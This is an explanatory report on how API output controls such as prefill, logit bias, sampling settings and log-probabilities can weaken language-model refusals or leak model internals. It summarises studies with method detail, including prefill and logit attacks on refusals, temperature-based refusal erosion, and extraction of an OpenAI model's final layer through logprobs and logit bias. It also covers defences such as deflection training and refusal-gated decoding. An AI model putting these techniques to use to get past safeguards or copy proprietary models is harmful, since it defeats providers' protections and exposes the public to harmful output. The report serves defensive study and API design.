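# Risks of Exposing Fine-Grained Output Controls in Model APIs

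## How hosted models choose words, and what callers can adjust

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek run large language models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends text and settings, some of which affect how the model produces its reply. Depending on the API, a caller can make a single word less likely, read how probable each word was, write the first words of the answer, or force the answer into a fixed format. Developers rely on these output controls to build models into ordinary software. Some of the controls can also weaken refusals, the model's trained behaviour of declining requests that break its rules, and some reveal information about the model itself. Providers therefore have to decide which controls to offer, and on which models.

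### From scores to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of one. Given the prompt and whatever part of the answer already exists, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Deflection*, a paper on attacks that tamper with logits, set out the standard formula, which for a single token *i* at step *t* reads:

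$$P(x_t = i \mid x_{<t}, p) = \frac{e^{z_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{|V|} e^{z_{t,j}}}$$

Here *p* is the prompt, $x_{<t}$ the tokens produced so far, $z_{t,i}$ the logit of token *i*, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The server draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

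Each new token thus depends on all the earlier ones. If the caller wrote the first ten tokens of the answer, the model continues from them just as it would if it had generated them itself.

Suppose the text so far is "To make soup, you'll need a" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens: "pot" with logit 4, "pan" with logit 2 and "ladle" with logit 1. The exponentials of the logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

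### Controls on the context

Beyond writing a prompt, callers can use prefill, which means writing the start of the model's answer and having the model continue it. Anthropic's API reference page *Create a Message* gives a harmless example. The user asks a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the Sun, and the caller starts the reply but stops at an opening bracket, so the model has little left to do but give a letter. Developers have used prefill to skip introductory chatter, set a format or keep a character's voice in role-play, as Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response* recommended. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* uses it to make an answer start as Python code. Some models don't accept prefill, and Anthropic's API returns an error when a caller tries it with one of them.

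Callers might also want to control the reasoning text that reasoning models write before they answer. The answer depends on this text, as it does on everything else that precedes it. Anthropic returns the reasoning text in "thinking blocks", which show at most a summary and carry an encrypted copy of the full reasoning for the caller to pass back unchanged. Anthropic explains that callers ordinarily pass it back to give the model the full context of a multi-turn conversation. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* lists another beta input field for its thinking mode, next to the field for the answer's opening.

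### Controls on the scores

Logit bias acts after the model has computed its logits and before the server draws a token. The caller specifies some tokens and a number for each, and the server adds each number to that token's logit. Developers use it to keep an unwanted word out of their product's answers or to favour a preferred one. OpenAI's API accepts values from −100 to 100, according to its *Create chat completion* reference page. Values between −1 and 1 slightly change a token's odds of being chosen, while −100 should ban the token and 100 should force its selection.

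A bias of −5 on "pot" lowers its logit from 4 to −1. The three probabilities become about 0.035, 0.705 and 0.26, and "pan" is now the likely next word. The general rule is easiest to see in odds, the probability that a token comes next divided by the probability that it does not:

$$\frac{P_i}{1-P_i} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_j}} \qquad \text{and, with a bias } b, \qquad \frac{e^{z_i+b}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_j}} = e^{b}\cdot\frac{P_i}{1-P_i}$$

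So a bias *b* multiplies a token's odds by $e^b$. The odds of "pot" fall from 5.4 to 0.036, a factor of about 148. The other two tokens gain the probability that "pot" loses, and the ratio between them stays the same. At the end of the allowed range the factor is $e^{100}$, a 44-digit number, which outweighs any realistic gap between logits.

The control can miss its target because it works on tokens rather than words or meanings. OpenAI warns in a help page that a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits into tokens, that a discouraged word can reappear as a different sequence of tokens, and that a bias on part of a word can affect other words containing that part. In the soup sentence, which the page also uses, the model may write "saucepan" when "pot" is discouraged, leaving the meaning almost unchanged.

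Structured output also works on the scores. It allows only tokens that fit a format supplied by the caller, usually a JSON schema, which specifies the fields and data types the output must have. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the server converts the schema into a grammar, works out after every token which tokens the grammar permits next, and sets the probability of all others to 0. For example, an opening brace is valid at the start of the output but not halfway through a field name. This is equivalent to a logit bias of minus infinity on a list of tokens that changes at every step. Developers use structured output to get data that other programs can read, such as contact details extracted from an email, the example in Anthropic's *Structured outputs*. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, training alone brought its model of the time to 93%,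 and adding the constraint raised the score to 100%.

A strict output format can leave a model no way to refuse in words. OpenAI dealt with this by letting the model refuse outside the schema and reporting the refusal in a separate field of the response.

### The draw, and what comes back

Three sampling settings control how the server picks a token from the model's probabilities. The server divides every logit by the temperature before the softmax step. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, while one above 1 spreads it more evenly. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p* and discards the rest. Top-k keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. Developers turn these settings down when they want consistent answers, as in data extraction, and up when they want variety.

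| Control | "pot" | "pan" | "ladle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Bias of −5 on "pot" | 0.035 | 0.705 | 0.260 |
| Format that excludes "pot" | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 |

Sampling settings do not change how tokens rank by probability. "Pot" remains the most likely token at any temperature, so a caller who wants "ladle" has to raise its probability and sample repeatedly. A logit bias or a required output format can reverse the ranking in a single request.

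Some APIs can also return log-probabilities (logprobs), the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its tokens, without changing the text. OpenAI offers them for each output token and for up to 20 of the most likely candidates at each position. Developers use them as a rough measure of confidence, for instance to send doubtful classifications to a person. Logprobs also reveal the logits up to an unknown constant, because each logprob is the token's logit minus a constant shared by every token at that position. The logprobs of the three tokens are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17, and the gaps between them, 2 and 1, are exactly the gaps between the logits.

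Few models offer the whole set. OpenAI notes that support for its settings differs from model to model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

### Why refusals are exposed

The model generates a refusal through the same loop as the soup sentence. Safety training raises the probability that the answer to a harmful request opens with an apology or a statement of inability, and the softmax step treats those tokens like any others. So a control that shifts probabilities, or changes the text they depend on, can also make refusals more or less likely. An output classifier, however, is a separate system that reads the model's output and can stop it, regardless of how it was produced.

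How easily a refusal can be overcome depends on how the effect of safety training is distributed across the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurement of this, using two small models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Each has a base version, without safety training, and a safety-trained chat version. The test requests were the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

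The Llama chat model opened 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock refusal phrases, and the Gemma chat model opened 96.7% with a single phrase. Qi and colleagues then placed similar phrases at the start of the base models' answers. Without them, the base models answered harmfully in 68.6% of cases for Llama and 85.4% for Gemma. With them, the rates fell to 2.1–16.4% for Llama and 1.0–14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. A text that begins as a refusal tends to continue as one, and a model learns that pattern from ordinary writing. Safety training could therefore get most of its measured effect by changing only the first few words.

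To find out whether it had done so, they took a harmful answer to each instruction from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and fed it, token by token, to the chat model and to its base model. At each position *k* they compared the two models' predictions for the next token by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, with zero meaning that they are identical:

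$$D_{KL}(k) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted much the same continuation as the model without the training. This pattern also showed in the model's behaviour. As the researchers supplied more of the opening of each harmful answer, the attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, here as judged by GPT-4) rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama chat model's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the predictions for the first tokens changed most.

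Qi and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training examples. People who write example answers for training do not naturally begin with harmful help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful beginnings that would be penalized.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, also give a mathematical reason why safety training mostly changes the start of a response. The gradients that update a model pass through the derivative of the softmax function. For a token's own logit, that derivative is *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 when the token has probability 0.5 and only about 0.01 when it has probability 0.99. After the first words of a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest with some confidence, so the later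 tokens contribute little to the gradient and the changes are concentrated at the start. The proof assumes near-certain prediction at late positions, but real models fall well short of that. In the measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token climbs sharply after the opening, but Lyu and colleagues describe values around 0.5. The argument therefore explains a tendency, but probably not the whole effect. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also look for the cause in the dynamics of training and describe the same concentration in early positions.

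### What later work found in newer models

The 2024 study's numbers come from models that are long out of date, but the pattern still held in 2025. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, fine-tuned a GPT model to give long harmful answers, cut these off at various lengths, and used the resulting openings as prefill for models including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On a standard set of harmful requests, a 25-token opening reduced refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% with a 100-token opening.

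These figures count refusals, not harmful answers. The test searched the next 50 tokens for typical refusal wording, so a model that changed the subject or refused later would have been counted as failing to refuse. The drop in refusals is too steep for such cases to explain all of it, but the rates are not directly comparable with attack success rates from studies in which a judge read the full answer.

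The weakness also exists after the opening of a response. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point inside a refusal and let the model continue from there. The rest of the answer could turn harmful even after a long stretch of refusal. They attribute this to the model's general tendency to continue whatever it is in the middle of, and see the first few tokens as only the most convenient place to exploit it.

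In four open-weight reasoning models, the internal state at the first token of reasoning often predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, even though the models still had room to reconsider. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple linear classifier to make this prediction for Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, was between 0.84 and 0.95. Predictions from the wording of the first token did little better than chance.

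They also cut the reasoning off after 20% of its length and sampled eight answers from that same beginning. The answers mostly agreed on whether to refuse, with disagreement below 0.2 on a scale where coin-flipping would score 0.875.

This bears only indirectly on output controls, because Ri and colleagues let the models write their own reasoning and did not test what happens when a caller writes it. The signal also appears as the model finishes reading the prompt, before it has produced any output, and deciding early is not a flaw when a request is plainly harmful or plainly innocent. Still, if later reasoning seldom overturns an early leaning in these models, there is little reason to count on it to undo one that a caller has introduced.

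Developers of training methods still start from this weakness. *ShallowDefend* (2026) calls current safety training shallow, but it cites the 2024 finding for this and does not take new measurements of current models. That paper and *SAVeR²* (2026) each report a training method whose effect extends past the first tokens. Rachidy and colleagues point out that even if a model is trained to recover and refuse partway through an answer, a caller who can alter the logits at every step can suppress the late refusal as well as the early one. A logit bias stays in force through the last token, whereas prefill sets only the beginning of the answer.

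### The caller, and three kinds of harm

The threat considered here comes from a paying customer, who can set any parameter the endpoint accepts and read whatever it returns. This caller cannot access the weights, inspect the model's internal states, or switch off a classifier that the provider runs on the output. But the caller can easily try again, since a single request to OpenAI's chat endpoint can ask for up to 128 alternative answers.

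Anyone who runs an open-weight model can set every control. Most of the experiments above used such models. They show what a control can do to a model, but callers can do the same to a hosted model only if its provider offers that control.

Most of this research focuses on the harm from suppressed refusals, where a caller uses a control to get text the model would normally decline to write. The damage depends on what information the model can supply and on whether an output classifier catches the answer.

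Copying the model is a separate risk to the provider, and it requires no harmful requests. A customer can train a rival model on the outputs, or use exact scores to infer facts about the model that the provider keeps secret. Log-probabilities are the obvious concern because they carry far more information per token than the text does.

A business that builds an application on the API can expose third parties to harm. The people who use the application are not the provider's customers and may not know which settings the developer chose. If those settings weaken refusals, whether deliberately or through carelessness, the effects fall on the application's users and possibly on people those users go on to harm. The provider sees only a single account. OpenAI lets developers send a stable identifier for each end user to help detect users who break its policies, and Anthropic has a similar field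 that it may use to detect abuse. Both fields are optional, so a provider can tell end users apart only if the developer fills them in.

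## Logit bias and sampling settings

Developers started using logit bias and sampling settings for ordinary reasons, and researchers later showed that both can weaken refusals. OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models. Anthropic and OpenAI no longer let callers change temperature or top-p on many of their newest models.

### Logit bias in ordinary software

Developers mostly use logit bias to ban words or to force a choice. A writing tool can suppress clichés, and a shop's chatbot can avoid naming a rival. For classification, a caller can add a large bias to the tokens for "yes" and "no" and limit the answer to one token. The caller then gets a machine-readable label and pays for only one token of output.

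Smaller bias values make a word slightly more or less likely. In OpenAI's example, a bias of 5 favours the word "microwave" in a sentence about reheating soup, and OpenAI suggests a lower number if the model repeats the word too often. Repetition is a natural side effect because the server adds the same number at every step, even just after the word has appeared.

Some customers miss logit bias when they change providers. In *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a post on Google's developer forum, O_P described moving a company's products from OpenAI to Google's Gemini models. Many of those products relied on logit bias to ban words or restrict the model to a short list of labels. O_P also asked Google to publish its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because callers need a token's ID to bias it. The respondent promised to raise the request with the product team.

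It is hard to find out which OpenAI models accept logit bias today. OpenAI documents the setting for its Chat Completions endpoint but steers new projects towards its Responses endpoint. Its help page refers to "supported" models without listing them. In 2025, Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, listed logit bias among the settings that reasoning models do not support. A developer who tried the settings one at a time reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the non-reasoning chat version of GPT-5 did accept logit bias. For the current generation, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* names the settings that callers must remove when a model reasons. Logit bias is not among them, but the guide does not list it as supported either.

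An endpoint can also accept a logit bias setting without applying it. In January 2025, a developer reported in *API parameter logit_bias is non-functional, not affecting output at all* that even the largest allowed bias did not change the answers of GPT-4o and several other models. Anyone who relies on logit bias for a product or safety test has to check that it works on the model they are using.

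### Why a ban on words can weaken a refusal

A caller who makes the usual first tokens of a refusal less likely makes all other first tokens more likely. Suppose that for some harmful request a model gives probability 0.90 to the most likely first token of a refusal, 0.08 to other tokens that begin refusals, and 0.02 to tokens that begin an answer. If the caller bans the most likely token, the softmax step divides its probability among the rest in proportion to their original probabilities, so refusals now have 0.80 and answers 0.20. Banning tokens with a total probability of *B* multiplies the probability of every other token by 1/(1 − *B*), which is ten in this example.

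The model in this example still refuses four times out of five because it has other ways to refuse. It can use different words or another language, refuse several sentences into the answer, or change the subject. This is the main reason logit bias is a blunt tool. The caller can only list tokens, which also occur in harmless text. Banning common negation words would damage a recipe or a legal summary as much as a refusal, and it would damage a harmful answer too. Models with very uniform refusals, such as the Llama-2 chat model, are probably the most vulnerable to logit bias.

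A hosted logit bias is also less flexible than the attacks in much of the research. Rachidy and colleagues define a logit manipulation attack as any function *A* that turns the logits at step *t* into new ones, given the text so far and the prompt. Logit bias on an API is the special case in which the caller adds the same list of numbers *b* at every step:

$$\mathbf{z}'_t = A(\mathbf{z}_t, x_{<t}, p) \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \mathbf{z}'_t = \mathbf{z}_t + \mathbf{b}$$

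Someone running an open-weight model can use the general form, for example by watching for a word that signals disapproval and replacing it with its opposite. Rachidy and colleagues describe an earlier attack that did this and also forced a compliant opening. Its developers found that the opening alone might not be enough, since a model may agree at first and then decline. Such experiments therefore give an upper limit on what a customer could do with logit bias alone.

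### A defence that does not depend on refusing

A caller who controls the logits can keep suppressing a refusal, so Rachidy and colleagues tried training models to respond harmlessly without refusing. Their method, Strategic Deflection, produces answers that sound cooperative and stay near the topic but leave out the harmful part. For example, a model asked for ways to rob a museum describes how museums protect their collections.

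They started from 100 harmful instructions and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as a harmless question on the same subject. They also collected 34 stock phrases that signal compliance. For every combination of instruction and phrase, the open-weight model Mistral-7B wrote two answers that began with the same phrase, one harmless (*y*⁺) and one harmful (*y*⁻). This gave 3,400 pairs, of which 2,890 went into training. The training method, Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), adjusts the model π to prefer the harmless answer to prompt *p* by minimizing

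$$L_{\text{prefer}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y^+ \mid p) - \beta \log \pi(y^- \mid p)\big)\right]$$

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. A second term keeps the model fluent by directly raising the probability of the harmless answer.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the compliant opening that both answers share contributes the same amount to both terms and cancels out. The preference part of the training therefore acts only on the text after that opening, where ordinary safety training has little effect.

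For the test, Rachidy and colleagues used AdvBench, a different set of 520 harmful requests, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each answer was harmful. They sent every request both unchanged and under an attack that forced a compliant opening and penalized refusal words throughout the answer. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Plain request, before | Plain request, after | Under attack, before | Under attack, after |
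|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 0.0% | 1.5% | 92.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.2% | 0.4% | 94.7% | 13.1% |

On Llama-2, they also tried Qi and colleagues' method, which trains a model to return to refusing after a harmful start. It lowered the rate under attack to 59.4%, compared with 34.9% for deflection. This fits the idea that a model does better with a response the attacker is not suppressing.

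The trained models still refused most plain requests. Explicit refusals fell from 95.8% to 85.6% for Llama-3.2 and by less than two percentage points for the other two models. Since harmful answers from Llama-3.2 also fell, to zero, the requests it stopped refusing must have received harmless answers. Scores on four general tests of 100 questions each rose or fell by only a few points.

These results are good for small models, but limited. The evaluation tested only one attack, which resembles the training data because both begin with a phrase of eager agreement. A customer would need both prefill and logit bias on the same hosted model to repeat the attack, and the figures do not separate the contribution of each control. The training method also made a large difference. With the same data and a related technique, Direct Preference Optimization, the attack's success rate on Llama-3.2 was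 72.6% instead of 8.5%.

Deflection can also mislead honest users, because a deflected answer looks like help, whereas a refusal makes it clear that they did not get what they asked for. A security consultant with a legitimate reason to ask about museum theft would have to notice that the model had answered a different question. Wrong refusals are already a nuisance, and developers would have more trouble finding wrong deflections in their logs.

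### Sampling settings and harmful answers

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang et al., 2023) is the best-known early warning about sampling settings. Safety evaluations at the time usually ran a model with one default configuration. Huang and colleagues tested open-weight chat models from the Llama 2, Vicuna, Falcon and MPT families, all now obsolete, under many values of temperature, top-p and top-k. They sampled answers to 100 harmful instructions and used a classifier to pick the most harmful answer to each. In some models, the attack success rate rose from 0% to more than 95%.

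Part of that increase came from leaving out the system prompt, the standing instructions that in some of these models told the assistant to be safe, and part came from having many tries. Still, the attack required no clever prompt and no access to the weights beyond the ability to run the model. As a fix, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B chat on answers sampled under many settings, so that the training covered the ways people would run the model. The attack's success rate fell from 95% to 69%. Rachidy and colleagues took their 100 training instructions from this study and also credit it with a version of refusal-word suppression.

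Temperature affects refusals because it changes the ratios between token probabilities. If one token is *r* times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is $r^{1/T}$ times as likely at temperature *T*. Suppose a model has only two possible openings at temperature 1, a refusal with probability 99% and an answer with probability 1%. At temperature 2, the ratio falls from 99 to about 10, and the answer's probability rises to about 9%. At temperature 0.5, the answer's probability is about 0.01%.

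A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and a high temperature makes all the unlikely ones more probable at once. This used to limit the danger, because the text tended to become incoherent before it could do harm. Newer sampling methods discard the least likely tokens using a cutoff that adapts to each position, so text stays coherent at temperatures that once produced nonsense.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured how higher sampling temperatures affect refusals. They tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. For each model, they first found the prompts it refused under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and then sampled ten answers to each prompt at higher temperatures. Three smaller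 safety models voted on whether each answer was a refusal.

At temperature 2, the maximum in OpenAI's API, an average of 91.9% of the sampled answers were still coherent refusals, ranging from 84.0% for the weakest model to 97.9% for the strongest. The erosion looks worse when measured by prompt, because for 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten samples was a coherent answer that did not refuse.

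If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of getting past a refusal, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is $1-(1-q)^n$. With *q* at 1% and 128 attempts, it is 72%. In practice, the chance of success varies between prompts. If all the refused prompts in this experiment had shared the average failure rate of 8.1%, ten attempts would have produced a failure for 57% of them. The actual shares were much lower. Some of the failures were incoherent text, but the gap also suggests that certain prompts account for many of the rest.

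*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports the same clustering. Models consistently refused most of its test prompts, but refused a smaller group only in some runs. Across five random seeds at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, received a refusal in one run and an answer in another. At temperature 1, the share was 12% to 24%. The overall rate of compliance did not rise steadily with temperature. That makes sense if the added randomness weakens a model's existing tendency to refuse or answer a given prompt, since the model may then refuse more often when given a prompt it would usually answer.

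Top-p can protect a refusal better than top-k. When a refusal opening has a probability of 0.97, top-p at 0.95 keeps only that opening, while top-k at 10 also keeps nine alternatives, however unlikely. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes a search for harmful answers that a model could produce under a given setting. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search succeeded for more than 90% of requests at every value of top-k tried, well above the rates for top-p. This shows that harmful answers exist among the permitted continuations, but not that a customer drawing a few samples would see one that often.

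The recent tests show a moderate effect. At a very high temperature, models still refuse a single request most of the time, whereas Zhang and colleagues removed most refusals with a short prefill. Howard and colleagues also counted refusals rather than harm, and their prompts included harmless ones that a model had refused by mistake, so some of the lost refusals did not reduce safety.

They also propose a way to keep high temperatures available. The server first generates a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, the server discards it and samples normally at the caller's temperature. If the text keeps matching, the server completes the greedy refusal and returns it. At temperature 2, this raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for prompts the model did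 not refuse. The method can only preserve refusals the model would make greedily, so it does nothing about requests the model is already inclined to answer.

### The withdrawal of sampling settings

Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, with an error. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates the model's launch to 16 April 2026. The rule also applies to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's migration guide tells developers to omit the settings and guide the model through prompts.

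The guide gives no reason for the change, and a safety motive would fit the details poorly. According to Anthropic's API reference, the older models accept temperatures from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default. Top-p and top-k can only discard tokens. Callers could therefore make the sampling distribution narrower than the default but never flatter, but the loss of refusals that Howard and colleagues measured comes from flattening. In the same release, Anthropic replaced fixed budgets for reasoning text with a general "effort" setting. The removal may be part of a wider reduction in the number of settings, although Anthropic does not describe it that way.

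OpenAI had restricted the same settings earlier on its reasoning models. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, developers reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that requests with a custom temperature failed. In the GPT-6 family, the restriction applies when the model reasons before it answers. Callers can use temperature and top-p on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna if they turn reasoning off. They cannot turn it off on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so they cannot change the settings on those models.

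Anthropic's rule is stricter. Opus 4.7 rejects custom sampling settings whether or not the caller turns on reasoning, which is off by default. OpenAI's migration guide does not explain its restriction either. One developer on the forum wondered whether it kept the reasoning stable, which is plausible because a long chain of reasoning has many points where an unlikely token could send it off course.

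The details have changed often enough that developers keep their own records. In another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a table compiled by users shows that GPT-5.2 accepted temperature and top-p with reasoning off, while most other reasoning models accepted neither. NVIDIA software for adding safety rules to AI applications strips temperature from requests to OpenAI's reasoning models but leaves top-p in place, on the ground that some of them accept it. Microsoft's list showed both settings as unsupported.

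Intermediaries can also hide whether a setting was applied. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, accepts sampling settings for Claude Opus 4.7 and silently ignores them, while the same request fails on Anthropic's own endpoint. A researcher who tested temperature through OpenRouter could wrongly conclude that it does not affect the model's refusals.

### What developers lose

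Developers who want repeatable output have the stronger complaint. One healthcare developer in the GPT-5 thread saw control over how much answers varied as a protection against clinical risk. Others had applications that relied on getting much the same answer each time. Setting a low temperature used to be the obvious way to do this.

Setting the temperature to 0 never made outputs fully repeatable. Anthropic notes that it did not guarantee identical outputs on its earlier models. OpenAI once offered a seed setting for repeatable sampling, but only promised a best effort and has since deprecated it. *The Instability of Safety* found that models still flipped between refusing and complying at temperature 0, but at about half the rate seen at temperature 1, so developers who lose the setting lose a useful way to reduce variation. Prompts can ask for a consistent style or a fixed procedure,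 but they cannot change how tokens are sampled. When the task is to choose a label, structured output is a better substitute because it excludes any answer outside the allowed labels.

How much removing the temperature setting limits variety depends on the provider. Anthropic's customers already could not raise the temperature above the default, so those who want more surprising text lose nothing. OpenAI's customers could raise it to 2. One developer who built role-play and fictional worlds with GPT-4.1 had worked out a suitable temperature for each project. Another planned to keep a storytelling application on that model because GPT-5 wrote worse stories and had no temperature setting. Variety is also useful outside fiction, and Howard and colleagues mention methods that sample several lines of reasoning on one problem and take the most common answer, which work only if the samples differ.

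The models still sample at their default settings, so repeated requests produce different text, and a prompt can ask for an unusual approach. This gives a writer less precise control than a numeric setting that can be raised by a tenth at a time. OpenAI's customers who want that setting also have to give up GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI calls its most intelligent model, because it is one of the models that never accept the setting.

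## Token log-probabilities and the provider changes of 2024

Log-probabilities add information about a model's text, including how close the model came to writing something else, whereas logit bias and sampling settings change the text itself. In 2024, researchers used log-probabilities to copy part of several OpenAI models, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Later work used log-probabilities to bypass models' refusals.

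### What the numbers add to the text

Suppose a model refuses two versions of the same request. The token most likely to open an answer instead of a refusal has a probability of 0.1% in the first version and 5% in the second. A caller who sees only text will probably read two similar refusals. Even if the caller samples the second version ten times, there is a 60% chance that no response starts with that token. With logprobs, one response to each version is enough to show the difference, because the token's logprob is −6.9 in the first and −3.0 in the second.

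The caller could also estimate these probabilities by counting samples, but that takes many of them. To estimate a probability *q* with a standard error of a fraction ε of its value, the number of samples needed is

$$n = \frac{1-q}{\varepsilon^2 q}$$

For a standard error of one tenth, that is 1,900 samples when *q* is 5% and about 100,000 when it is 0.1%.

Someone trying to get past a refusal can use token log-probabilities to tell whether each attempt brings the model closer to answering. With only the text, most failed attempts look alike. Safety testers can use the same values to find fragile refusals before anyone exploits them.

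The first token is only a rough guide to whether a model will refuse, since the refusal can come later in the answer. If a model reasons before answering, the probabilities of its answer also depend on the reasoning it wrote in that run.

### How researchers copied a layer of OpenAI's models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used only the public API to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models and the width of three more. The team came mostly from Google DeepMind and universities, and one member worked at OpenAI.

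The method relies on how a language model produces its logits. Most of the network turns the prompt *p* into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state, written *g*(*p*). The last layer is a matrix **W** that turns the hidden state into one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}\, g(p), \qquad \mathbf{W} \in \mathbb{R}^{|V| \times h}, \qquad h \ll |V|$$

GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden states of the first Llama models had between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. If a model computes 100,000 logits from a hidden state of only a few thousand numbers, *h*, every list of logits it can produce lies in an *h*-dimensional subspace of the 100,000-dimensional space.

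In the soup example, the logits of "pot", "pan" and "ladle" were 4, 2 and 1. If the hidden state had only two numbers, one logit would always follow from the other two. For example, the logit of "ladle" might always be the logit of "pot" minus that of "pan", divided by two. A prompt that gives "pot" 1 and "pan" 5 would then give "ladle" −2. Anyone who collected a few such triples would see that they all lie on a plane and know that the hidden state had two dimensions.

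For a real model, Carlini and colleagues collected logits for more than *h* random prompts and put them in a matrix **Q**. This matrix equals **W** times a matrix of hidden states, so its rank, the number of independent directions in it, cannot exceed *h*. Because rounding errors slightly obscure the rank, they used a singular value decomposition, which measures how far the data extend in each direction, and looked for the point where the values suddenly drop. For five of six open models, the result was within one of the published width. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

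The same decomposition also recovers the layer itself in the form **WG**, where **G** is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. The outputs alone cannot determine **G**, because multiplying **W** by **G** and the hidden state by the inverse of **G** leaves every logit unchanged.

OpenAI's API did not return full lists of logits. It returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens, and this is where logit bias came in. A caller could add a large bias to any token, which pushed it into the top five, and then subtract the bias again. If *R* is the token that was already most likely, *y* stands for the returned logprobs and *b* for the bias on token *i*, then

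$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + b$$

The constant that separates logprobs from logits cancels out when one token's logprob is subtracted from another's. A bias of 10 raises the logit of "ladle" from 1 to 11, which puts the logprob of "pot" 7 below that of "ladle". Adding the 10 back to −7 gives 3, the amount by which "pot" originally exceeded "ladle". By repeating this across the vocabulary, a caller could rebuild the whole list four tokens at a time.

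Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five models, with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI confirmed that every width was correct and asked them not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models.

| Model | Width (*h*) | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
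| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the full layer only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. To avoid exposing the weights of the other three models, they only estimated how much extraction would cost.

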